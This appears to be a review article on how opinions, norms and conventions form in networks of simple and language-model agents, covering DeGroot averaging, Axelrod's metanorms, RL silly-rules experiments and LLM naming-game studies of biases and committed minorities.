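The hub has this much influence partly because it puts so little weight on the outer agents' opinions. If it put 0.5 on them instead of 0.1, its influence weight would fall to 0.5 and the effective number of sources would rise to about 4. If it ignored them, its influence weight would be 1 and everyone would eventually adopt its opinion. In DeGroot's model, a single agent that never listens can therefore determine the consensus, provided that all the others listen to it, directly or through intermediaries, whereas a committed minority in a large naming game must exceed a critical mass to win in a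 reasonable time.

The group in the star agrees quickly, but its agreement is poor evidence that it is right. Suppose each of the 101 agents starts with an independent estimate with a typical error of 10. Averaging all the estimates equally would give a typical error of about 1. The group's final opinion has a typical error of 8.3, only a little lower than a single agent's.

### When a large group finds the truth

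In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) proved that when agents average opinions in this way, their opinions converge on the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence weight of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero. In the star, the hub's weight stays at 0.83 however large the group becomes, so the agents' opinions do not converge on the truth.

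The main idea of the proof is simple when every agent's starting estimate has the same error variance. The variance of the final opinion is then proportional to the sum of the squared influence weights. If the largest weight is *w*, this sum is at most *w*, because every weight is at most *w* and the weights add up to 1. The sum is also at least *w*², since it includes the square of the largest weight. So the group's error goes to zero if and only if *w* does. For example, if no agent has more than 1% of the influence, the group's typical error is at most a tenth of an individual's.

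A group can fail the test without one dominant member. If ten agents together hold 80% of the influence, at least one of them holds 8% or more, no matter how many others join. Golub and Jackson call such prominent groups an obstacle to learning. They also found that the speed of agreement is unrelated to whether the group reaches the truth. In the star, for example, the gap between the hub and the outer agents shrinks by 60% every round, whether there are ten outer agents or ten thousand.

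Hubs that arise through preferential attachment don't necessarily cause this failure. Suppose linked agents listen to each other, and each agent weighs all its contacts equally. An agent's influence weight is then its number of links divided by the sum of all agents' link counts. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents, one of the oldest would have about 500 links, only 0.5% of that sum. The effective number of sources is roughly 4,000, and the largest weight falls as the network grows.

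The outcome is quite different if newcomers listen to the agents they link to but those agents don't listen back. If five founders listen only to one another, they hold all the long-run influence no matter how many newcomers join, so the effective number of sources can't exceed five. A map of links that leaves out who listens to whom would look the same whether or not the listening is mutual.

The theorem assumes that agents start with independent estimates that are right on average. If all the estimates are 10% too high, the group's answer will be too. The theorem also assumes that agents keep averaging with fixed weights and that the group is connected well enough to reach agreement. The agents are naive in that they treat repeated opinions as fresh evidence. In the star, the opinions the hub hears from the outer agents partly reflect its own earlier opinion, which it then counts again.

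DeGroot's model also assumes that an agent takes in every opinion it gives weight to. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for language model agents.

### Brokers between groups

An agent with few contacts can still matter if it connects groups that have no other contact. Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, and each agent is linked to everyone else in its group. The only route between the groups is through a broker with one contact in each.

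In 1977, the sociologist Linton Freeman proposed a measure of such positions called betweenness. An agent's betweenness is the number of pairs of other agents whose shortest connection runs through it. If a pair has several equally short connections, it counts as the fraction of them that run through the agent. The broker scores 100, because each of the ten agents in one group can reach each of the ten in the other only through it. Its two contacts score 99 each. The other eighteen agents have nine links each but score 0.

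High betweenness doesn't guarantee a large influence weight. If every agent averages its contacts' opinions equally, the broker's influence weight is about 1%, compared with nearly 5% for an equal share. The broker's power comes from being able to stop or change what passes through it. Suppose everyone in one group starts at 0, everyone in the other starts at 100 and the broker starts at 50. If the broker follows the averaging rule, both groups end at 50. If it stops relaying opinions, the groups stay at 0 and 100. If it always stays at 70, both groups eventually move to 70.

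A broker's starting opinion can also count for much more when few agents begin with any information. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* extends DeGroot's model to such cases. An agent's influence is then roughly proportional to the share of uninformed agents that first hear the news through it, with well-connected agents counted more heavily. Suppose the broker and one ordinary member of the first group are the only agents that begin with information. Everyone in the second group first hears the broker's version, so the broker's influence weight rises from about 1% to about half.

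Betweenness measures an agent's opportunity to affect others, not its actual effect on them. It is calculated as if messages always took the shortest route, and it counts pairs of agents that may have nothing to tell each other. If the two groups opened a second route, the broker could lose much of its power at once.

### Influence without an opinion

DeGroot's model treats the weights as given. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (Jackson and Golub, 2007) examined how influence changes when agents redistribute their trust. When software selects what each agent reads, the people who run the software can redistribute the agents' trust for them.

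Suppose agent A estimates that a delivery will take 20 days, and agent B estimates 80. The operator of their channel sets it up so that B gives A's estimate a weight of 0.4, while A gives B's a weight of 0.1. Each agent puts the rest of its weight on its own estimate. A's influence weight is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and they settle on 32 days. If the operator swaps the two weights, they settle on 68 days. The swap changes the answer by 36 days, although the operator has given no estimate and neither agent has said anything false.

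This power is limited in the model because an average can't fall outside the range of the opinions that go into it. No choice of weights could make A and B agree on 100 days. An operator that wanted that answer would have to find or introduce an agent whose opinion was 100 days or more, though one probably wouldn't be hard to find in a large and varied population. An operator can also affect the outcome unintentionally, for example by ranking posts by how many readers they attract.

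The music market provides some evidence that such choices matter. Salganik and Watts report that the typical Gini coefficient in the eight worlds was about 0.34 when songs appeared in random order and about 0.50 when the list was sorted. The songs' average ranks in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, so sorting the list increased inequality but had little effect on which songs tended to do well.

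Showing people false information had a more direct effect. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked popular and popular ones looked unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not sustain itself across the market as a whole. Companies that rank the feeds on platforms for AI agents could influence their users in similar ways.

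## Rules upheld by punishment, 1986 to 2025

Conventions such as shared names sustain themselves, but many norms don't, because an agent does best by breaking the norm while everyone else keeps it. Punishment can remove that advantage, but the punisher usually loses something too, so each agent would rather let the others punish. If every agent does this, nobody punishes anyone and the norm fails.

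### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his programs and analysed them mathematically in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). In Axelrod's game, twenty agents each get one opportunity per round to defect, which means breaking the norm. The last row of the table applies only to a second version of the game, described below.

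| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the punisher |
| An agent punishes another for ignoring a defection | −9 for the agent that ignored it, −2 for the punisher |

A defection lowers the group's total score by 16 points, even if nobody punishes it. For each opportunity to defect, the program randomly picks a chance between 0 and 1 that any given agent will see the defection, and the agent deciding whether to defect knows this chance. Agents act according to two traits, boldness and vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness is greater than the chance of being seen, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees.

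Each agent's traits are fixed, but the population evolves. After every four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies, those that scored well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally alter the copies' traits.

If everyone is fully vengeful and the chance of being seen is 50%, a defector gains 3 points but loses 85.5 on average. An agent that punishes also loses 2 points, while bystanders lose nothing and benefit just as much if the punishment deters anyone. Less vengeful agents therefore tend to leave more copies. As vengefulness declines, defecting becomes safer and boldness spreads. In the end everyone defects and nobody punishes, which leaves each agent with −16 points per round, compared with 0 if nobody had defected.

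Axelrod ran this simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. For a simplified version with continuous traits, they also proved that total collapse is the only state in which a lone agent with different traits would always do worse than the rest.

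### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod's proposed remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to enforce another norm. In the second version of his game, the other 18 agents can punish an agent that sees a defection and ignores it. Each of them is as likely to notice the omission as the defection, and its vengefulness determines how likely it is to punish either one. If the chance of being seen is 50% and everyone's vengefulness is 0.5, an agent that ignores a defection saves 2 points but loses 40.5 on average. The norm became established in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if conditions were favourable enough at the start.

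Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but the norm usually collapsed when they ran the simulations for longer. The starting conditions did not matter in the long run, because mutations can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

The norm is vulnerable because it works so well. A defection puts the defector 4 points ahead of each other agent, since it gains 3 and they lose 1. If all the others punish every defection they see, defecting gives an agent an advantage only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The few remaining defections are therefore hard to spot, and so is a failure to punish them. When the chance of being seen is below about 1.2%, an agent that ignores a defection loses less on average from being punished than the 2 points it saves by not punishing, so forgiving agents gain a slight advantage. As they multiply,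 fewer agents are left to punish them, so forgiveness becomes advantageous at higher chances of being seen, and eventually bold agents can defect openly.

Vengefulness can also disappear by accident. If nobody defects for several generations, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, and chance alone determines which agents leave more copies. By the time someone defects again, there may be too few punishers left to uphold the rule.

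Galan and Izquierdo then changed other features of the game that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapses sooner and rarely recovers |
| Costs and penalties for punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly |
| Pairs of agents picked at random, with the higher scorer copied | The norm almost always collapses in the long run |
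| Reward for defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm survives in almost all runs |

The last result is surprising, but it has the same explanation. A bigger temptation leads agents to defect even when the risk of being seen is somewhat higher. Their continued violations sustain enforcement by giving the others more chances to catch those who fail to punish.

The smaller penalties in the second row are arguably more realistic than Axelrod's. In his game, an agent can gain at most 3 points per round from defecting, but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may complain about a colleague who arrives late to a meeting, but they seldom complain as strongly about those who say nothing to the latecomer.

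Metanorms may still be useful despite these results, since a norm that lasts for hundreds of generations may be good enough, and it is unclear how much real time a generation represents. But Axelrod's five short runs could not show whether metanorms prevent collapse or only delay it. Galan and Izquierdo note that he lacked the computing power to find out.

Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms* (2009), generally supported Axelrod's results. The two replications also differ on whether agents that punish defectors must be equally inclined to punish non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without this link, because agents could follow the norm without losing payoff by enforcing it. *The evolution of metanorms* gave agents separate probabilities for the two kinds of punishment and found that the link was not necessary.

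### Why a group might benefit from pointless rules

Human societies also punish people for breaking rules that seem to serve no purpose, such as rules about what to wear or which harmless foods to avoid. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield called these "silly rules" and argued that they can help members of a group judge whether its important rules will be enforced. Serious violations may be too rare to provide much information, but trivial ones happen more often, and the group's response to them suggests how it would respond to a serious one.

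For example, suppose a newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to punish 80% of violations or only 40%. After it sees one serious violation punished, the probability that the rate is 80% rises from 50% to 67%. If it also sees members punish eight of ten trivial violations, the probability rises to 98%. If they punish only three, it falls below 1%. Trivial rules can therefore keep members from abandoning a well-policed group after one alarming incident, and help them leave sooner if enforcement has broken down.

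The argument depends on the same members punishing violations of both trivial and important rules. If a group were strict about clothing but lax about theft, its trivial rules would give newcomers false confidence. Trivial rules also make members give up harmless activities and put effort into punishing one another for them.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports another possible benefit. Its agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. They began with no concept of a rule or a punishment, saw only coloured pixels, and had to learn even how to move around usefully.

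Eight agents at a time collected berries in a two-dimensional world, earning 4 points for each. Berries of one colour were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. This delay made it very hard for agents to learn which berry had harmed them.

The researchers could make a berry taboo. An agent that ate a taboo berry then changed colour to the other agents, but not to itself. Any agent could fire a "punishing beam". It lost 20 points for doing so, and an agent hit by the beam lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, though the group still lost 20.

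Some populations had no taboos, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier manuscript of the paper, reports that during training agents first stopped punishing those that had done nothing wrong, then got better at punishing violators, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Agents in the populations without taboos never learned to spend less time poisoned.

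At first, agents with two taboos broke them more often than agents with one, and so punished one another more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues argue that chasing and hitting a violator takes the same skills whichever rule it broke, but an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. The pointless taboo therefore gave agents more practice at enforcement, and better enforcement made it easier for them to learn to avoid the poison.

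The second taboo had a weaker effect on total reward. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared the populations with one and two taboos in each. The second taboo produced a statistically robust gain in two of the ten periods, both in the middle of training. After that, the cost of maintaining a useless rule may have cancelled out the benefit. Köster and colleagues say that such costs weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

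They also checked whether populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 across 15 populations with one taboo and −0.50, just short of statistical significance, across 15 populations with two. This is consistent with their explanation, but the correlations could also arise because some populations learned everything faster.

The experiment concerns how agents learn to enforce a rule, not where rules come from. The researchers chose the taboos, and the simulation identified every violator without error and rewarded agents for punishing them. In Axelrod's game an agent loses 2 points by punishing, so the main difficulty is explaining why anyone would do it. Here an agent gains 15, which removes that difficulty. Köster and colleagues compare their arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a public authority declared people outlaws but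 left enforcement to ordinary citizens, who could take an outlaw's property.

### Learning what to punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn the content of a norm as well. An agent that comes close enough to another can zap it with a harmful beam or leave it alone. The simulation counts a zap as disapproval and restraint as approval. It makes every decision public, along with what the deciding agent could see at the time.

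Each agent uses this record to train a classifier to predict whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The designers also gave agents a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of.

Small accidents can then grow into norms. If agents happen to zap idle neighbours slightly more often than busy ones early in training, the classifiers begin to predict disapproval of idleness, so agents zap idle neighbours more. These zaps enter the public record and strengthen the prediction, until the punishment outweighs the benefit of idling. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It resembles how an early lead grows in the naming game, except that here agents punish those who don't conform.

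In two simulated problems where agents had an incentive to free-ride on others' work, groups with this design developed norms that reduced free-riding and raised agents' average reward. But the mechanism amplifies whatever pattern appears early, so a group can settle on a worse norm than it could have. Vinitsky and colleagues consider this a realistic feature of the model.

An advantage of the design is that agents don't need to reveal their goals or rewards to one another. For instance, self-driving cars from competing companies could learn a new city's customs from a shared database of when drivers honked at each other. People could also contribute to it by honking. However, anyone able to add or delete entries could change what the cars learned to avoid and to punish.

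*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) shows that agents can learn and maintain norms without punishment. Its agents infer rules from what others do and are designed to comply with the rules they infer. The paper distinguishes between a sanction's role as evidence that a norm exists and its role as a reason to obey it. Agents that already know the norm and are disposed to follow it need neither. Language models may often be in this position, so their obedience to a rule is weak evidence that other agents are enforcing it.

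### Norms among language model agents

In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), Ren and colleagues designed an architecture called CRSEC to give language model agents norms. Its four parts cover the life of a norm:

1. **Creation and representation.** Some agents act as "norm entrepreneurs" and propose norms, which the system stores in a standard form.
2. **Spreading.** Agents pick up norms by talking to others and watching what they do.
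3. **Evaluation.** Each agent checks whether a norm it has come across makes sense, and over time combines related norms.
4. **Compliance.** The agent takes the norms it has accepted into account when it plans and acts.

Ren and colleagues tested the architecture in Smallville, a simulated town inhabited by language model agents. Norms became established and conflicts between agents decreased. Thirty human evaluators judged the results favourably.

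The agents worded norms, passed them on and decided which to accept, but the designers specified that there would be norms, that certain agents would promote them and that agents would consult them before acting. The result is therefore better evidence that engineers can build a working norm system than that language models would develop one unprompted. None of the four parts is a mechanism for punishment, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would accept a loss to enforce a norm.

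In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami based their simulations on Axelrod's metanorms game but had language model agents discuss what to do in ordinary language. Through these conversations, the agents formed norms against cheating and metanorms under which they would punish those who let cheats go unpunished.

These agents could state a rule and give reasons for it, whereas Axelrod's could only inherit a number for vengefulness. However, the researchers gave them a game built around cheating and punishment, and the agents may have reproduced its textbook solution from their training data. A more convincing test would disguise the game and compare agents that talk to one another with agents that receive the same instructions but have no contact.

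Later experiments tested whether agents use costly punishment well, and the results varied by model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents repeatedly decide how much to give to others, and the most successful agents' strategies passed to the next generation. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, populations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than they had without punishment, but populations of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

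In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), agents played a public goods game in which they could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another by giving up some of their own payoff and a group without this option. Some models reached and sustained a high level of cooperation, while in others cooperation fluctuated or declined. OpenAI's o1 models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less than some models without this training. One possible reason is that they were better at noticing that an individual gains by contributing nothing and leaving enforcement to others. The same incentive undoes the norm in Axelrod's first game.

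Developers have since replaced all of these models, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest. The differences between them matter more, because they suggest that punishment which sustains a norm among copies of one model may fail among copies of another, even with the same rules and payoffs.

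## Language model agents settle on shared names, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built "generative agents", language model agents that formed relationships and planned parties with one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) lists their work among the studies that established such simulated societies as a research method. Agents that plan parties have many human examples to imitate, but Ashery and colleagues used a much simpler task in their study, published in *Science Advances* in May 2025. Their agents chose among letters of the alphabet.

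### The experiment

Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. At each step, the program drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt contained the rules, its score and a record of its last five games. The program reshuffled the list of letters for every choice, so agents couldn't coordinate by always taking the first one.

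The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. It did not mention a population or a change of partners, and agents earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. The model had to give its choice before its reasons, and the program cut off its output after six tokens (words or pieces of words). Unlike many newer models, the agents therefore could not reason in writing before they chose.

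Ashery and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first quizzed the models about the rules and the record of play. The models answered most kinds of question correctly at least 80% of the time, although Llama 2 often miscounted how many times a player had chosen a letter.

Shared conventions formed with all four models. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one took over. Three of the models reached agreement by about population round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, defines a population round as a number of games equal to the number of agents. By that definition, 15 rounds are 360 games. Each game involves two agents,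 so an agent plays about 30 of them.

Ashery and colleagues also tested larger populations and longer lists of letters, using only Llama 3. Groups of 200 agents agreed after a similar number of population rounds. Groups choosing from all 26 letters also agreed, but they settled on "A", a letter that agents already preferred and that the main experiment left out.

### How an even start leads to an uneven result

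Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents already preferred some letters when their memories were empty. Llama 2 and Claude agents had no detectable preference on their first move, but their populations also settled on some letters more often than others.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and ran 40 populations of each model.

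| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split. The collective bias towards M is clear in the three Llama models. It is less certain in Claude, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

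The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 different histories and recorded what it chose next. After a single game, it almost always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. These two habits can't explain the bias, because they apply equally to every letter. With only two letters, they can't explain agreement either. If one agent says M, the other says Q and both switch, the number of agents who will say M next time stays the same.

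How agents behave after longer histories explains this. In the table below, "M/Q" means that an agent said M and its partner said Q. Each row pairs a history with its mirror image, in which M and Q are swapped.

| First two games | Chose M next | Mirror image | Chose Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| M/Q, then Q/M | 84.8% | Q/M, then M/Q | 45.1% |
| Q/Q, then Q/M | 93.6% | M/M, then M/Q | 84.1% |
| Q/M, then M/M | 100% | M/Q, then Q/Q | 99.6% |
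| M/M, then M/M | 99.9% | Q/Q, then Q/Q | 98.9% |

If a model treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal. The largest gap is in the top row, where an agent has failed twice after saying and hearing each letter once. It usually says M if it heard M last, but it says Q less than half the time if it heard Q last.

By their third game, agents are about equally likely to have any of these eight histories, and on average they choose M 56.3% of the time. The history in the top row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the lean towards M. In the second game, agents lean very slightly towards Q, so anyone who stopped testing there would predict the wrong winner.

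This modest lead grows as agents continue to meet, until Q disappears. Suppose two agents each choose M with 56.3% probability. They match on M in 32% of games, match on Q in 19%, and differ in the other 49%. Agents that match on M almost always choose it again, so their next partners encounter M more often. Agents that differ come away with new mixed histories, which again tend to favor M. Many agents also meet partners that have played more games and lean further towards M.

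The bias is collective in that it appears only after agents have played each other. But it comes from how a single model responds to different histories, so a researcher could find the asymmetry by testing one agent. With two letters and a memory of five games, there are 1,365 possible histories to check. The researcher would still need to know which histories are likely, which depends on how the group plays.

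Ashery and colleagues don't explain why Llama 3.1 treats M and Q differently, but they did test whether the cause was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. They gave the untuned version of Llama 3.1 two random strings of letters and digits, chosen so that it had almost no initial preference between them. On its second choice, it chose one string 63% of the time, so this kind of bias can arise without tuning. But the untuned model did not reliably repeat a successful choice or switch after a failure. Tuning may have contributed to those habits, although the unusual names could also explain the untuned model's inconsistency.

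The strength of the bias depends on the names. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but chose F over J in only 24 of 40, which is consistent with chance. Some pairs of random strings also produced lopsided results.

### Real words and larger groups

The process that produces a harmless preference for M over Q can also favour some words for people over others. Flint and colleagues tested eleven pairs of words, many chosen because they were likely to reveal social biases. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1.

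Calling a model for every choice would have been too slow for very large populations. The researchers instead extracted each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible history, then had simulated agents choose using these stored probabilities. They report that the simulations closely matched runs with live agents. This method lets researchers run thousands of populations with little computation, but it can't capture anything a model might do outside the fixed format, such as asking its partner a question.

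In groups of 24, playing the game changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- Agents that initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices implied.
- Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" came to favour "African".
- Agents that initially leaned towards "straight" over "gay" more often settled on "gay".

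These examples held for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Populations of these two models favoured "his" over "her", while populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her", although all four models had nearly identical first choices.

Group size also affected which word won. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small population, but luck tends to average out as the population grows, so the models' shared preference decides instead. As the size of GPT-4o populations increased, the share that chose "African" rose from 63% to 100%. Above a certain size, which varied greatly between models and words, every population that agreed chose the same word. For Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", two agents were enough. For QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the result in populations of around 10,000.

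A bias can also reverse as the group grows. Individual Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Large Llama 3.1 populations sometimes failed to agree on a single word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Testing one agent or a small group can therefore give the wrong idea of how thousands will behave.

### Committed minorities

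Ashery and colleagues next tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established letter. They filled every agent's memory with successful games using one letter, then replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always said the other. For most models, they looked for the smallest committed group able to produce near-complete agreement on its letter within 30 population rounds.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
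|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Claude's threshold is close to the 25% found in experiments with people, but the Llama models' thresholds range from zero to two-thirds. For all three, M was harder to dislodge than Q. A single threshold would therefore be misleading, even for one model.

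The figures are also less comparable than they look. Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, and a shorter memory lowers the threshold in some models of human behaviour. The researchers ran each Llama 3 experiment only three times, compared with ten for the others. A minority that failed within the 30-round limit might also have succeeded with more time.

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that populations in which every agent remembered only Q switched to M with no committed agents. Occasional deviations may have started the change. In the tests with two-game histories, agents that had matched twice on Q still chose M 1.1% of the time, while those that had matched twice on M chose Q 0.1% of the time. An unexpected M makes the game fail, and the partner then often switches to M. In Young's theory, random errors favour neither of two equally good conventions, but the theory assumes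 that errors are equally likely in both directions.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar experiment on smaller models with committed minorities of 10% to 40%. Two models switched with a committed minority of 20%, five needed 30% or 40%, and for two others no minority he tested was large enough. He recorded the smallest tested minority that succeeded in at least half of the runs, so the exact thresholds may be somewhat lower.

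### Had the models read about the game?

Language models' training data probably includes some of the research on how people form conventions. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that Ashery and colleagues' agents might be reproducing the findings of that research. Data leakage means that researchers test a model on material from its training data. An observer who sees only the agents' choices can't tell whether they are forming a convention or reproducing a known result.

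To check whether models recognised the game, Barrie and Törnberg described its rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the game would end in agreement, but less reliably.

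This shows that the models had relevant knowledge, but not that they used it during the game. The first question also invites a model to look for a matching theory. Bin Tareaf asked his models a similar question outside the game and found that their ability to recognise an experiment did not predict how they behaved in it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked eight models, five times each, whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player. So the knowledge that Barrie and Törnberg had found was largely about two players who "lock in" to their first successful choice. If agents in a population did this, pairs that had matched on different letters would keep using those letters, and the group would never agree.

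The reply also cites the committed minorities, which could not have changed a group's choice if agents were following a script in which the group agrees and then sticks to its choice. Under such a script, Llama 3.1 populations also would not have abandoned Q without outside pressure.

These arguments are convincing against a script that fixes the group's outcome, but less so against the possibility that agents learned their individual habits from writing about coordination games. An agent that had learned to switch after a failure would keep failing to match a committed minority, so it would keep switching towards the minority's letter. The experiment would produce the same result whether the agent got this habit from such writing or from somewhere else.

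The collective bias is harder to attribute to published research, because equally good names are equally likely to win in the standard naming game. Training could still be the ultimate source of the bias, since the text Llama 3.1 learned from could have led it to treat M and Q differently, even if none of that text was about conventions.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a convention emergent. Flint Ashery and colleagues count a convention as emergent if local interactions produce a shared choice without a central authority, whatever the agents knew beforehand. Barrie and Törnberg want evidence that agents organise themselves much as people do, rather than imitate descriptions of people doing so. They acknowledge a similar problem in studies of humans, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. In their reply, Flint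 Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage is an important concern and that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a match, the simulation code limits an agent's options to the matched name, which would make it trivial that the agent picks that name again. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that the real question is how pairs with different names come to share one. The follow-up study answers the objection better. Its agents had a record of only their last five games and could always choose either word, yet their populations nearly always agreed.

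### New labels, rules and models

Renaming the options is the simplest way to disguise a game. Ashery and colleagues found that populations still agreed when the researchers used random strings as names or rewrote the instructions as a story or a list, so the result probably didn't depend on particular letters or phrases. But Barrie and Törnberg point out that a model could still recognise the structure of the game. They suggest inventing an entirely new game or controlling the training data, both of which are difficult.

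Bin Tareaf came closest to an independent replication. He ran the game with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five games on twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions in most or all runs. In six of them, agents appeared to agree at once, reaching a convention after 50 games, the earliest his test could detect one. For the five whose records he kept, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 games.

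This apparent coordination without negotiation could have come partly from the setup, because all the agents saw the names in the same order and the program recorded the first name on the list whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five models still agreed on the same name as before, but now needed 75 to 129 games. One other model agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

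Shuffling the lists separates a preference for a name from a preference for the first position. The results show that agents adjusted to one another, but also that they started much closer to agreement because they shared a preference. The simple agents in the ordinary naming game have no such preference, and they took a median of 2,076 games to agree.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs so that agents earned points for choosing different names. He reports that this did not reverse the tendency to form conventions, and he takes this as a sign that the finding is robust. But if agents keep choosing the same name even when differing earns points, the reward for matching can't be sustaining the pattern. A shared preference, or a habit of matching learned in training, would explain it better.

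Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the payoffs. When Bin Tareaf described an agent's character in a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs in which Phi-3 populations formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Giving agents a self-interested character raised the share from zero to 100% for a small version of Llama 3.1.

De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, changed the rules more radically. Ordinary code picked names at random from 10,000 English words and kept each agent's word list. The language model acted only as the listener. Given its own list and a proposed word, it output yes or no on whether to add the word. If the output was yes, the code deleted every other word from both agents' lists. The agents received no points and no record of past games.

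An ideal listener says yes to every word it knows and no to every word it doesn't. If *π* is the chance that a listener says yes to a known word and *φ* the chance that it says yes to an unknown one, De Nobili and colleagues calculate that a large population with two remaining words moves towards agreement when

3*π* − 2*φ* − 1 > 0

The left side equals 2 for an ideal listener and 0 for one that always says yes, in which case the outcome depends on luck. A listener that never accepts unknown words needs to recognise known ones only just over a third of the time.

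The researchers ran populations of 150 agents on small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-3. Nearly all the populations agreed on a word. The exception was Phi-3 at the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model's answers least random. Its agents had not agreed after 175,000 games and had each collected more than 30 words. At the highest temperature, Phi-3 recognised only about 30% of known words, which is too few for agreement according to the formula, but its populations still agreed quickly. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for groups of this size.

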